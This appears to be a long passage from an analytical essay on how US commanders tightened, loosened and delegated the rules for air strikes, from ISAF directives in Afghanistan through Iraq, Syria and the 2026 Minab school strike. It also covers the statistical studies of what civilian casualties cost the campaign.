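Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, after McChrystal had to leave because of a magazine article in which his staff disparaged political leaders. Petraeus reviewed the directive and found that some lower commanders had been adding their own restrictions. In an interview with Kolenda and colleagues, he called the "layers of approval and second-guessing in some tactical units" excessive. Units lost chances to strike while their requests went up the chain of command.

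This was practical drift toward requiring more approvals, the opposite of what Rasmussen and Snook described. The approving officers' incentives probably explain it. A commander who approved a strike that killed a family could expect an investigation, and perhaps an inquiry ordered by Karzai, but if he refused a strike and some Taliban got away, usually nobody asked him why. A Ranger commander who served in 2010 said that his men complied largely because "we did not want to be responsible for shutting down the Task Force", the special operations unit they belonged to.

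When each level of command adds its own margin of caution, the rule can become much stricter than the top commander intended. Suppose a general accepts strikes when the chance that civilians are present is below 10 percent, and each of three headquarters under him halves that figure. The captain at the bottom must then work to 1.25 percent. This example is hypothetical, and the published parts of the real directives contain no such percentage. Extra layers also do not guarantee better checking, since a staff officer thirty miles away may know less than the captain about who is in a compound.

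### Petraeus's revision, August 2010

Senators had questioned Petraeus about the uneven rules at his confirmation hearing, and many people expected him to relax them. He issued his directive on 1 August, and press accounts disagreed on whether it loosened or tightened the rules. APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes* (2010), relaying a Reuters story, reported that the directive could make air strikes easier, because some troops had been avoiding them out of caution. The Associated Press (2010) reported that he had kept McChrystal's curbs while stressing self-defence. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement* summarised a Time article saying he had expanded the ban.

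The text that ISAF (2010) published on 4 August explains the confusion. Petraeus forbade subordinate commanders to restrict the guidance further without his approval, and told them all to reinforce the right and obligation of self-defence. Both changes favoured soldiers who called for help. But he also wrote that the commander approving a strike "must determine that no civilians are present". A commander who could not assess the risk to civilians could not strike, except under two classified conditions concerning danger to ISAF or Afghan troops. Officers could no longer assume that a building was empty because it was in ruins or had been bombed before.

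McChrystal's strictest limits had applied to residential compounds. For other places where civilians might be harmed, he had asked commanders to "scrutinize and limit" force, which left them a lot of discretion. Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, therefore concluded that Petraeus raised the standard of civilian protection even as he lifted the restrictions that subordinates had added. Kolenda advised three ISAF commanders and has a stake in the reputation of these reforms, but the wording of the directives supports him. In his longer report, he adds that the new test did not cover strikes planned in advance, which had their own checks. Both directives also contained secret exceptions, so it is unclear how much stricter the second one was.

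Felter and Shapiro emphasise a different change. McChrystal had openly accepted that restraint would put troops at risk, whereas Petraeus made protecting troops and protecting civilians equal moral imperatives. Their reading is compatible with Kolenda's. An approving officer now had to know more about who was in the building, but fewer officers could refuse a request, and soldiers in serious danger had a stronger claim to help. Some requests that a cautious brigade would have refused in June could therefore go ahead in August, but the new rules also blocked some that McChrystal's wording had allowed.

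Petraeus also required an Afghan unit on every patrol and operation. About 85 percent of tactical operations had already included one, according to *Tactical Directive Stresses Coalition, Afghan Partnership* (Garamone, 2010). Petraeus reasoned that Afghans would recognise ordinary behaviour that foreigners misread. But they could also misinform their partners, as the contractor at Azizabad apparently had.

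### Allen, Dunford and Karzai

General John Allen replaced Petraeus in 2011 and signed a new directive on 30 November. It required troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, every compound was civilian, and civilians were present wherever there were signs of habitation, "until otherwise apparent". The text ISAF (2011) released also ordered an investigation of every allegation of civilian casualties. Allen later explained that troops had often mistaken normal activities for hostile ones. The presumption helps prevent such errors because an observer who sees a man digging beside a road at dusk needs a positive reason to call him a bomber.

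Allen was confident when he issued this directive, writing that the insurgency was "in disarray". He was under much more pressure when he made his next change. On 6 June 2012 an air strike in Logar province killed 18 civilians, and six days later he ordered pilots not to drop bombs on civilian dwellings.

In February 2013 an air strike that Afghan forces had requested killed ten civilians in the village of Chawgam. Four days later Karzai banned his forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas. The restriction came from the Afghan government rather than ISAF, but General Joseph Dunford, by then ISAF's commander, said that he supported it and that the coalition could operate effectively under it. McNeill had allowed strikes on houses when the mission required them, but less than six years later there was hardly any way left to obtain one.

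### Counting the dead

In August 2008, the month of the Azizabad strike, McKiernan created the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which collected data on the casualties that ISAF caused. Joint teams of Afghan and ISAF investigators followed in 2009. In mid-2011, Petraeus expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, which analysed incidents, made recommendations to the commander and dealt with outside organisations.

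These records changed how commanders thought about the problem. In April 2010 Felter's advisory team briefed ISAF's leaders on a study showing that insurgent attacks rose for weeks after civilians died. "That really affected me," McChrystal recalled. When officers feared that a new directive would restrict them too much, Allen used data to show them that troops dropped the vast majority of their bombs in open country, so a limit on strikes in populated areas would rarely affect them. The mistakes came from the far fewer strikes near people's homes. Allen said commanders supported the change once they had seen the figures.

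Analysis also helped ISAF choose the right remedy. Larry Lewis, the civilian casualty analyst, studied hundreds of incidents and found that troops had mistaken civilians for fighters in half of them. A presumption that people are civilians might prevent such mistakes, whereas using smaller bombs would not.

The cell came close to Rasmussen's remedy of showing people where the danger lies. Yet Kolenda and colleagues judge that by mid-2009, almost a year after the cell was created, neither it nor the early directives had made an appreciable difference, and somebody with authority still had to act on the numbers. The cell may deserve some credit for what followed, since McChrystal and Allen would have had a harder time persuading sceptical officers without it.

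It also depended on soldiers who could inspect the site. Lewis examined 21 strikes in which ground investigators had found civilian casualties, and the first assessments from aerial video had missed them in 19. Allen therefore ordered ground assessments wherever they would not put his troops at greater risk. The Afghan government set up a tracking team in May 2012, but it lacked both kinds of oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. It had no proper "patrol" because it relied on reports from the security forces, and no "fire alarm" because ordinary people had no way to complain to it.

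### Fewer troops, and the change of 2017

ISAF's mission ended in 2014 and most American troops went home. In 2015, US air strikes killed about as many civilians as in 2014, though there were roughly a third as many strikes. Common Dreams (2016) reported worries that targeting had become less accurate or that the US had quietly changed the rules.

In October 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, a failure that required no change in the rules. The US military's investigation found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and that the special operations commander on the ground had lacked the authority to direct the attack. He had relied mainly on information from Afghan partners and could not tell the hospital from an intelligence headquarters. Sixteen people received non-criminal punishments. A strike like this makes up a large share of one year's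 total, so the 2015 figures cannot show a general decline in checking. Kolenda and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that sparing civilians is a skill soldiers lose without practice.

By 2017 American aircraft could generally attack the Taliban only when the enemy was close to Afghan forces or their American advisers. That October Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, told Congress that he had removed this proximity requirement because such restrictions "did not allow us to employ the airpower fully". The White House had let him change the rules if that would speed up the war. General John Nicholson, the commander in Afghanistan, could now decide to bomb an assembly area or a training camp far from any fighting. Mattis added that nobody should mistake this for a "laissez-faire" approach, and that the US would still do everything humanly possible to avoid killing innocent people.

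Just Security's *The Newly Relaxed Rules of Engagement in Afghanistan and Civilian Casualties* defended the decision, arguing that the law of war requires a reasonable judgement that a target is lawful, however near it is to friendly troops. The article also suggested that strikes during a firefight may be more dangerous to civilians because they are rushed. This is a good argument, and it fits the contrast Human Rights Watch had found between planned and unplanned strikes. Striking a training camp that analysts have watched for a week should be less dangerous to civilians than striking a compound with a gunman on the roof.

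The old requirement had also kept down the number of strikes. Without it, total harm could rise even if each strike received as much care as before, or more. Civilian deaths from air strikes rose steeply over the next two years. Determining how much of that rise came from the rule change and how much from a general escalation would require statistical analysis, not just a comparison of the rules' wording.

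After the US signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, American air strikes nearly stopped without a new directive. The Afghan Air Force, operating under rules that ISAF generals had not written, stepped up its own attacks, and air strikes continued to kill civilians.

### Crawford's account of the drivers

In *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (2020), a paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University, the political scientist Neta Crawford argues that the US loosens its rules when commanders fear that they are losing or want leverage over the enemy. In her account, it tightens them when outside pressure coincides with a belief inside the military that civilian deaths are harming the mission. She reads the escalation after 2017 as an attempt to push the Taliban into negotiating, for which the US accepted more danger to civilians.

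The US military rejected the paper the day after it appeared. Colonel Sonny Leggett, its spokesman in Afghanistan, called the analysis "one-sided" and said it relied on disputed data and ignored the civilians killed by the Taliban and Islamic State, as Gul (2020) reported in *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*. He added that casualties from American strikes had "all but ceased" since the February agreement.

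His point about the data has some merit. The military and the UN often disagree about who counts as a civilian, and they once classed the same taxi driver differently because he had given a fighter a ride. The other objections are unconvincing. Insurgents did kill many more civilians, but that is irrelevant to why the Americans changed their own rules. If strikes stopped once the Taliban had signed, that is roughly what Crawford would predict of a campaign meant to provide leverage.

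Her account fits some of the turns much better than others:

| Turn | Written rule | Fit with Crawford's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, McNeill | Tighter | Good on outside pressure; the belief was only beginning to spread |
| September 2008, McKiernan | Slightly tighter | Weak: great pressure, little change |
| July 2009, McChrystal | Tighter | Good, though fear of losing led to restraint |
| August 2010, Petraeus | Tighter test, no added local limits | Partial: the pressure came from soldiers and senators |
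| November 2011, Allen | Tighter | Partial: strong belief, no single crisis |
| 2012–13, Allen and Karzai | Tighter | Good |
| October 2017, Mattis | Looser | Good |

McChrystal's case is awkward for Crawford's theory, because he feared defeat as much as any commander in the war and responded by tightening the rules. Fear of losing evidently pushes commanders to change something, and the direction depends on what they think is going wrong. McChrystal thought that ISAF was driving people to the Taliban, while Mattis thought that the enemy was sheltering behind American restrictions. Crawford's second condition, the belief that civilian deaths harm the mission, therefore seems to explain much of both the tightening and the loosening.

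It is easy to attribute a decision to someone's beliefs after the fact, so this part of the theory is hard to test. McChrystal is a fairly safe case because he had been making the argument for years and had discussed it with Kolenda before taking command. Outside pressure is easier to observe. *Air Power, International Organizations, and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan*, a commentary that draws on interviews and on casualty data from 2008 to 2013, found tentative evidence that international organisations made the killing of civilians from the air less severe. Perkins goes further and argues that particular strikes clearly caused the changes of 2009, 2012 and 2013. The short delays between the strikes and the changes make this convincing for 2012 and 2013, but the change of commander in 2009 makes the cause harder to identify for that year.

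The 2010 revision shows a kind of pressure that the theory leaves out. Soldiers and their representatives in Congress wanted fewer restrictions to keep the troops safe, rather than to win faster or gain leverage. Petraeus made concessions on self-defence and on the added layers of approval but kept the protection of civilians.

McKiernan's failure to do more in 2008 also suggests that a commander can give up air strikes more easily when he has another way to fight. McKiernan was under intense pressure after Azizabad and said that his forces must not become the people's enemy, but his September directive mostly repeated old procedures. He was short of soldiers, whereas American troop numbers roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, so his successors could surround a village or wait outside it in situations where he might have had to call in an air strike. By 2017 most of the troops had left,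 and aircraft were Nicholson's strongest remaining tool.

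## Iraq, Syria and after, 2014–2026: who may approve a strike

By the summer of 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State had captured large parts of Iraq and Syria, including the cities of Mosul and Raqqa. The war against it depended on aircraft from the start. The United States began bombing the group that August, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces did most of the fighting on the ground. American commanders in this war mostly changed who could decide that a strike met the required conditions, whereas ISAF's commanders in Afghanistan had mostly changed the conditions themselves.

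### From Florida to the theatre of war

The early restrictions were tight. Soon after the bombing spread to Syria in September 2014, American planners located seven buildings in Raqqa that Islamic State used as headquarters. The buildings were lawful targets, but commanders put them off limits because a strike would have killed or wounded bystanders, a retired officer told Military Times. Officers in Iraq who wanted a strike with a high risk to civilians needed approval from a four-star general at US Central Command, the Tampa, Florida, headquarters for American operations in the Middle East.

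In autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave more of this authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who was running the war from the region. Six defence officials told Military Times that until then the rules had allowed for civilian casualties only in very limited cases. After the change, several areas had a casualty value of up to 10. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest missions still went to the White House for approval.

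The public learned of the delegation from a newspaper about half a year later. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, then confirmed it but insisted that it "does not translate to more civilian casualties", as The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas* reported. He was describing a change in who decides, but the six officials also described a greater tolerance for civilian deaths. A value of 10 was not extraordinary by earlier standards. The retired officer recalled values of 26 for some targets in Iraq in 2007 and 9 in Afghanistan in 2010. Another account put the Afghan value as low as 1, so it probably varied by target there too.

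Even Warren's narrower claim is doubtful, because delay is an unintended check on strikes. Suppose officers send 100 requests to Tampa. The general there refuses 5, and another 40 targets move before he answers, so aircraft carry out 55 strikes. If MacFarland decides instead, by the same standard, he also refuses 5, but he answers sooner, so only 5 targets move and aircraft carry out 90 strikes. If the average strike kills 0.2 civilians, civilian deaths rise from 11 to 18.

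The military would have had difficulty noticing such a rise. In spring 2016 it acknowledged that its more than 40,000 bombs had killed or wounded 26 civilians, about one for every 1,500 bombs. A senior official told Military Times that the true figure was almost certainly higher, but that even ten times as many would be exceptionally low. A year later the coalition had admitted 220 casualties, while Airwars, a London monitoring group, put the death toll at 2,700.

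### The December 2016 directive

In March 2017, as Iraqi forces fought through the dense western half of Mosul, the Los Angeles Times visited the coalition's strike cell in Baghdad, a command post where staff watched surveillance video and checked requests for air strikes. A coalition member who could see the target could propose a strike, or the cell could build a case from at least two separate kinds of intelligence. Staff scanned the area for civilians. A coalition commander then had to approve the strike, and Iraqi officials had to agree. The air controller could still call it off if, for example, a stranger walked into view. Brigadier General Rick Uribe, one of the approving officers, showed the newspaper a video of a target the coalition had decided not to strike, a militant holding a child in front of him.

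This caution helped only with requests that reached the cell. A December 2016 directive had let some troops call in strikes without going through the cell. American advisers were by then working with Iraqi brigades and battalions, close to the front, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. An Iraqi general under mortar fire could now call an American lieutenant colonel directly for support. The December changes also let Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, delegate authority to approve certain strikes to lower commanders, and he did so, according to The Cipher Brief.

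On 17 March 2017 an explosion destroyed a block in al-Jadida, a neighbourhood of west Mosul, and killed more than 100 people sheltering there. Some reports put the number at 200. Within a week, American operations also killed around 50 people at a mosque in Syria and 40 in a school full of displaced families, according to ProPublica.

Military officials gave reporters different answers about whether the rules had changed. Colonel John Dorrian, the coalition's spokesman, confirmed to the Associated Press that the December directive adjusted the rules of engagement. A month later, Captain Jeff Davis, at the Pentagon, told the New York Times that nobody had loosened them. Townsend acknowledged "relatively minor adjustments", which he would not describe because they were classified, and said they had played no part in the deaths. One public affairs officer said that procedures had changed but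 the rules of engagement had not.

These statements can be reconciled. As far as anyone outside the military could tell, the directive changed the approval requirement but not who counted as a lawful target or how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A spokesman could call that change procedural and leave it out. But approval was the stage at which somebody checked the video for children, so the procedure mattered a great deal to people in Mosul.

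Sarah Margon, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said the change could explain rising casualties because there were now "less U.S. eyes on the target". Colonel Joseph Scrocca, Townsend's spokesman, said every strike still met the same standard and needed approval from both a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer. He did not really answer her point, since two officers can approve a strike that fewer people have examined.

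It is much less certain whether delegation caused the al-Jadida deaths. The American investigation, published that May, concluded that a bomb aimed at two snipers had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, and that neither the coalition nor the Iraqis knew about the civilians inside. A strike cell with more time might have seen families going in, but it could also have missed them, since Scrocca said Islamic State was smuggling civilians into buildings to bait the coalition into attacking.

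The wider rise in casualties had other possible causes. The coalition's bombing increased by almost a quarter, from just under 5,700 bombs in November and December to more than 7,000 in January and February, according to The Washington Times (2017). The fighting had also moved into streets where more civilians lived close together.

### The case for delegation

The Cipher Brief's article defends Townsend's decision on legal grounds, but it also quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on the advantages of referring decisions to senior commanders, who usually have a better idea of how valuable a target is and more resources for taking precautions. The coalition gave up some of these advantages for speed when Iraqi forces had gone from defending to attacking and needed help quickly. The article calls this "a rational military decision". Junior commanders still had to obey the law of war and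 any conditions Townsend set, and he could take the authority back from anyone who used it badly.

Faster approval also saved work on decisions that were nearly identical. Warren gave the example of oil trucks, which the coalition was attacking to cut off Islamic State's income. The decision was much the same for each group of trucks, and asking Tampa every time could mean losing the target.

The argument from troops' safety is even stronger. If a machine-gunner on a rooftop is firing at Iraqi soldiers, soldiers die while the request for a strike goes up the chain of command. A rule that makes them wait in order to protect the family downstairs also gets people killed, even if none of the dead are American.

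Local knowledge is a less convincing reason for delegating strike approval here. A captain who saw children at the gate that morning knows something that headquarters does not. An American adviser on the telephone to an Iraqi general may know less about the target house than the staff in Baghdad, even though he is nearer to the fighting. At Azizabad, in Afghanistan, a local partner's tip apparently sent the patrol to the wrong people.

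Townsend's power to take authority back was useful only if he knew which strikes had gone wrong. The coalition counted 220 civilian deaths and Airwars counted 2,700, so a subordinate could have had a terrible record without Townsend knowing. Airwars may have overcounted, but even if the true number was half its figure, the coalition was missing most of the deaths. A commander who delegates the check before a strike needs a better check afterwards, and the coalition did not have one.

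### When nearly every strike is self-defence

Troops under attack cannot wait for a full review, so armies let them request strikes with less review. This also gives people who want to strike other targets a reason to describe those targets as threats.

In December 2021 the New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed much of the bombing in Syria. Former members of its task force said the operators classed nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting, because this let them act quickly and with little oversight. Larry Lewis, the civilian casualty analyst, had seen the Pentagon's classified data for Syria and told the newspaper that the rate of civilian casualties was ten times what he had found in similar operations in Afghanistan. Townsend blamed the deaths on the misfortunes of war.

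This is a kind of practical drift that Snook's theory does not quite describe. Operators moved their cases into a category that required fewer steps, so they did not have to drop any, and the written rule stayed the same. In the official record, each strike would appear properly authorised as self-defence. The broad American definition of hostile intent made it easier to classify strikes this way. Some distant strikes may have qualified, because a truck bomb ten miles away could reach allied troops within the hour. But when almost every strike in an offensive counts as defensive, the category no longer separates urgent cases from ordinary ones. Delegation made the problem harder to catch because the people who wanted a strike also chose its label.

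Careful review afterwards might still have exposed the pattern, but ProPublica quotes a study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon, which found that such review was lacking in the battle for Raqqa. Military leaders "too often waved off reports of civilian casualties" and rarely learned from strikes that had gone wrong.

### The plan of 2022

Jim Mattis, who had loosened the Afghan rules in 2017, later ordered a review of civilian casualty procedures under pressure from Congress. It came out in 2019, and public interest soon faded. During the withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The defence secretary by then was Lloyd Austin, who as a general had, by Gersten's account, granted every request to exceed the casualty cut-off. The Kabul strike and a series of New York Times investigations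 pushed him to order a reform.

His department published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. About 200 people worked on it, around 30 of them at the new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Michael McNerney, lead author of the RAND study, directed the Center.

The plan dealt mainly with what approving officers knew, and much less with their rank. Staff were to map where civilians lived and moved, and keep the list of forbidden targets up to date. "Red teams" were to challenge the planners' assumptions, including whether a target was what it seemed. A shared database would collect cases of civilian harm so that commands could learn from them. Rasmussen would probably have approved, since these measures helped people see where the danger was.

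Critics said that the law of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who needed to act fast. Experience in Afghanistan partly supports the claim about a chilling effect, because nervous headquarters there had refused strikes that the rules allowed. But a commander still makes the decision after an adviser tells him that a building is a school.

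The reform moved slowly even while its leaders supported it. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and even then it assigned some simply to "combatant commands". It tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices' self-reports, and one official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. Central Command, which had done much of America's bombing since 2001, still had only a draft regulation on civilian harm. The Joint Staff disputed several of these criticisms but, according to the inspector general, supplied no further evidence.

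### Dismantling without a decision

In February 2025, a few weeks after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the Center or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the department's written policy on civilian harm. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal.

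His department behaved as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the database, which had been on track for its first use on 1 October 2025. An official at one command told the inspector general that the command had largely got rid of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another official did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. Federal law still required the department to have a civilian casualty policy, comply with it and run the Center.

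The written requirement had not changed, so this resembles practical drift, but it happened in months. Staff stopped the work because they expected their superiors to abolish it, not because quiet days had made it seem pointless, as in Snook's explanation. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, thinks even this account is too lenient. In The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), he called the inspector general's report a whitewash and said that leaders had targeted the whole programme for immediate shutdown. Bryant lost his job after speaking out, so he is not impartial. But in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, and in June its budget estimates cut the programme's money and posts. Both requests support his view that this was more than hesitant officials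 waiting for instructions.

The Center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to its annual report, which The Intercept obtained (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). Central Command's team of ten shrank to one, although ProPublica's sources said the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The Center was also developing an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. This could turn out to be a case of substituting AI for staff, but the 97 percent figure doesn't measure how many schools the assistant would fail to identify.

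Other restraints weakened at the same time. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the teams that studied the civilian environment, according to Human Rights Watch. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force. If they are right, the Pentagon was again letting more junior people approve strikes, while removing the staff who could have told them what a strike would hit.

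When the inspector general asked for a plan to comply with the law, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that none was needed. He said the department was complying because it had appointed the required official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed, because the law also requires the official and the Center to do certain work.

### The school in Minab

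On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces were fighting another country's military and did not need Iranian villagers to turn against an insurgency or point out roadside bombs. On 2 March Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement".

On the first day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators put the total at 175 or more and wrote that this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. President Trump blamed Iran, but The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) revealed in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces carried out the attack.

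The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target, and had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 showed that the school had its own entrance and was fenced off from the navy buildings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A surveillance tool detected the change, but the information never reached the targeting database. An analyst reportedly raised concerns as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026).

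The software for developing targets alerted users to verify old intelligence again. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts. Two of his anonymous sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A US official told him that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Both accounts can be true, because bypassing the alerts would remove a check on errors already in the database.

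The Minab school strike suggests that advance planning and the involvement of senior commanders are not enough to make a strike safe. Human Rights Watch had found almost no civilian casualties from planned strikes in Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008. But the school was on a list of targets chosen in advance, so short notice cannot explain the mistake. Planning protects civilians only if somebody uses the time to look at the target again. In Mosul, the worry was that junior officers were approving strikes with too little information, but if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders set aside the warnings about Iran.

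Former members of the civilian harm programme told ProPublica that they would have started checking the list of forbidden targets months before the war. This was one of their main tasks, and it was the check that failed. But the wrong entry had survived for years, including while the programme was growing, and the former members want to show that their work mattered. A full staff would have been more likely to catch the error, but nobody can say by how much.

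### Learning nothing from a strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence after a strike of this importance, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. CNN's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed. Officers had a reason not to ask for a review, because an earlier one had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director had later lost his job.

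The investigator from outside Central Command submitted his findings in April, but more than 120 days after the strike the administration had neither released them nor directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Central Command also learned little about its other strikes. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of, after American forces had used more than 13,600 munitions. Airwars had recorded more than 300 such incidents. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about reports that 22 schools had been hit, Cooper answered, "There's no way we can corroborate that." The database that the Army had stopped funding could have helped. Outside groups were raising the alarm, as in McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" model of oversight, but the Pentagon had given up much of its ability to investigate.

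### Restraint when the population is not the prize

Restraint seems to depend less on the type of war than on the beliefs of the people in charge. ISAF's generals restrained their troops largely because they thought killing civilians would lose them the war. That reason is weaker in a war between states, where the military aim does not require winning over the population, and restraint was weak in Iran. But the cuts began a year before that war and applied everywhere, including places where the generals' reasoning still held. In Somalia, where the US was fighting Islamist insurgents, it carried out 21 strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, by one think tank's count. Villagers there said a strike in September 2025 had killed a respected elder who mediated between clans, the kind of death that McChrystal thought created new enemies.

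Cooper thought restraint mattered outside counterinsurgency too. In a memo dated 26 May 2026, he told his forces that "protecting civilian life is part of our culture" and that they must distinguish fighters from civilians in every engagement. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) made the memo public in June. Cooper argued that obeying the law of war gave the US legitimacy, kept its partners' support and made its forces more effective. Officials on the Joint Staff and at the regional commands had given the inspector general similar reasons, adding that a strike on the wrong target wastes munitions. None of these benefits depends on winning over Iranians, so commanders can have a selfish interest in restraint in a war between states too, though probably a weaker one than ISAF had.

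Cooper's spokesman called the memo "a general reminder to the force" and one of many. Cooper did not announce a new approval requirement or restore the nine posts that his civilian harm team had lost. Before the Black Hawk shootdown in 1994, a similar reminder failed within about a week. Fighting with Iran resumed in July, but without a reliable count of civilian deaths, Central Command could not have shown whether the memo had changed anything.

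McChrystal had been able to do more because he could rewrite the directive for his whole force and the defence secretary shared his concern. Cooper believed in restraint and could write to his troops, but Hegseth controlled the budget and the staff and regarded many of the restrictions as a hindrance. Cooper could do little to restore restraint while his superiors were removing the people who put it into practice.

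Congress had more leverage because the Pentagon cannot formally close the Center without its approval. Bryant thinks pressure from lawmakers and the press has kept it open. In a letter of 5 July from Representative Crow's office (2026), lawmakers asked Hegseth how many people still worked on civilian harm and whether Central Command had finished its regulation before the war began. They also noted that Colby's review of the Center was six months overdue. So far the law has preserved an office of nine people, and two defence officials told The Intercept that those nine are not allowed to investigate the strike on Minab.

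## Statistical studies of what tighter and looser rules did

ISAF's generals restrained their troops because they believed killing civilians would bring more attacks. Many soldiers believed the restraint was getting them killed. ISAF's unusually detailed records let researchers test the generals' belief fairly well, but the soldiers' belief is much harder to test.

### What harming civilians cost ISAF

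*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) compares the records of ISAF's Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell from January 2009 to March 2010 with 24,937 reports of firefights, shelling and roadside bombs, sorted by district and two-week period. The Cell's records list 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents, with insurgents responsible for more than 86 percent of the casualties.

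ISAF harms more civilians where the fighting is heavy, and those places will see more attacks afterwards whether or not the deaths provoked anyone, so a simple comparison of districts would mislead. Condra and colleagues got around this by using the role of chance in civilian casualties. How much fighting a district sees is fairly predictable, but whether a stray shell hits a field or a home is mostly chance. In their data, the district, the month and the recent level of fighting together explained about 63 percent of the variation in attacks, but only 3 percent of the variation in the casualties ISAF caused.

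They then grouped districts in the same quarter of the year that had similar recent histories of violence and a similar ethnic make-up. Within each group, they compared places where ISAF had harmed more civilians with places where it had harmed fewer. Attacks had followed much the same course in both until the casualties occurred, and then rose where ISAF had done more harm. They estimated that an average incident, with two casualties, led to one additional attack over the next six weeks in a district of 83,000 people. The effect peaked after about 14 weeks.

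The rise in violence appeared almost entirely in Pashtun areas and did not spread to neighbouring districts, which suggests that relatives and neighbours were taking revenge. If Taliban propaganda had been the main cause, a notorious air strike should have raised violence in other districts too, and Condra and colleagues found no sign of that. The strikes at Azizabad and Garani influenced Karzai and Washington, but strikes like these apparently did not lead men in distant provinces to join the insurgency.

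The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and colleagues estimated six additional attacks in the July 2010 version of their paper, then reduced the estimate to one in October. Even one looks too high. The matched comparison gives 0.03 additional attacks for each casualty, with both measured per 1,000 people. Two casualties therefore predict 0.06 additional attacks, or 0.18 if the 0.03 is an average for each of three fortnights.

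The same method found no lasting effect in Iraq. An earlier analysis of weekly data by Condra and Shapiro found a brief effect of about 0.63 additional attacks in the week after an average coalition-caused incident in a Sunni district. Felter and Shapiro later reported about two additional attacks over two weeks, and said the public phoned in fewer tips about insurgents for a week. Attacks fell when insurgents killed civilians. Condra and colleagues think insurgents in Iraq's crowded cities depended on their neighbours' silence, while those in the Afghan countryside were short of fighters and could recruit them from angry families. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two countries, and the Iraqi casualty figures came largely from press reports.

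In Afghanistan, the extra attack might come three months after the casualties and hit a different patrol. Only a headquarters with records for the whole country could connect the two. This helps explain why generals and soldiers disagreed so stubbornly about restraint, since each side was reasoning sensibly from what it could see.

### Half as many casualties per fight

These results concern the consequences of civilian harm and do not show whether the rules reduced it. To test this, Felter and Shapiro divided the number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents, from January 2009 to January 2010. The ratio was about 0.04 before McChrystal's July directive and 0.02 after it. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout. If fighting had moved away from villages, the insurgents' ratio should have fallen too, so the change probably came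 from something ISAF did.

The decline began in late May, before McChrystal had arrived or written anything. That date may be partly an artefact, because Felter and Shapiro plotted a four-week average. ISAF logged roughly 1,500 combat incidents in a typical four weeks, so if the tracking cell recorded the 26 deaths at Garani on 4 May, that one strike added about 0.017 to the ratio, nearly as much as the whole later fall. A backward-looking average would drop Garani around the start of June, and the ratio would then fall even if nobody had changed their behaviour. But the ratio had been near 0.04 since January, so Garani can explain when the decline seems to begin but not why the ratio stayed at half its old level into the following winter.

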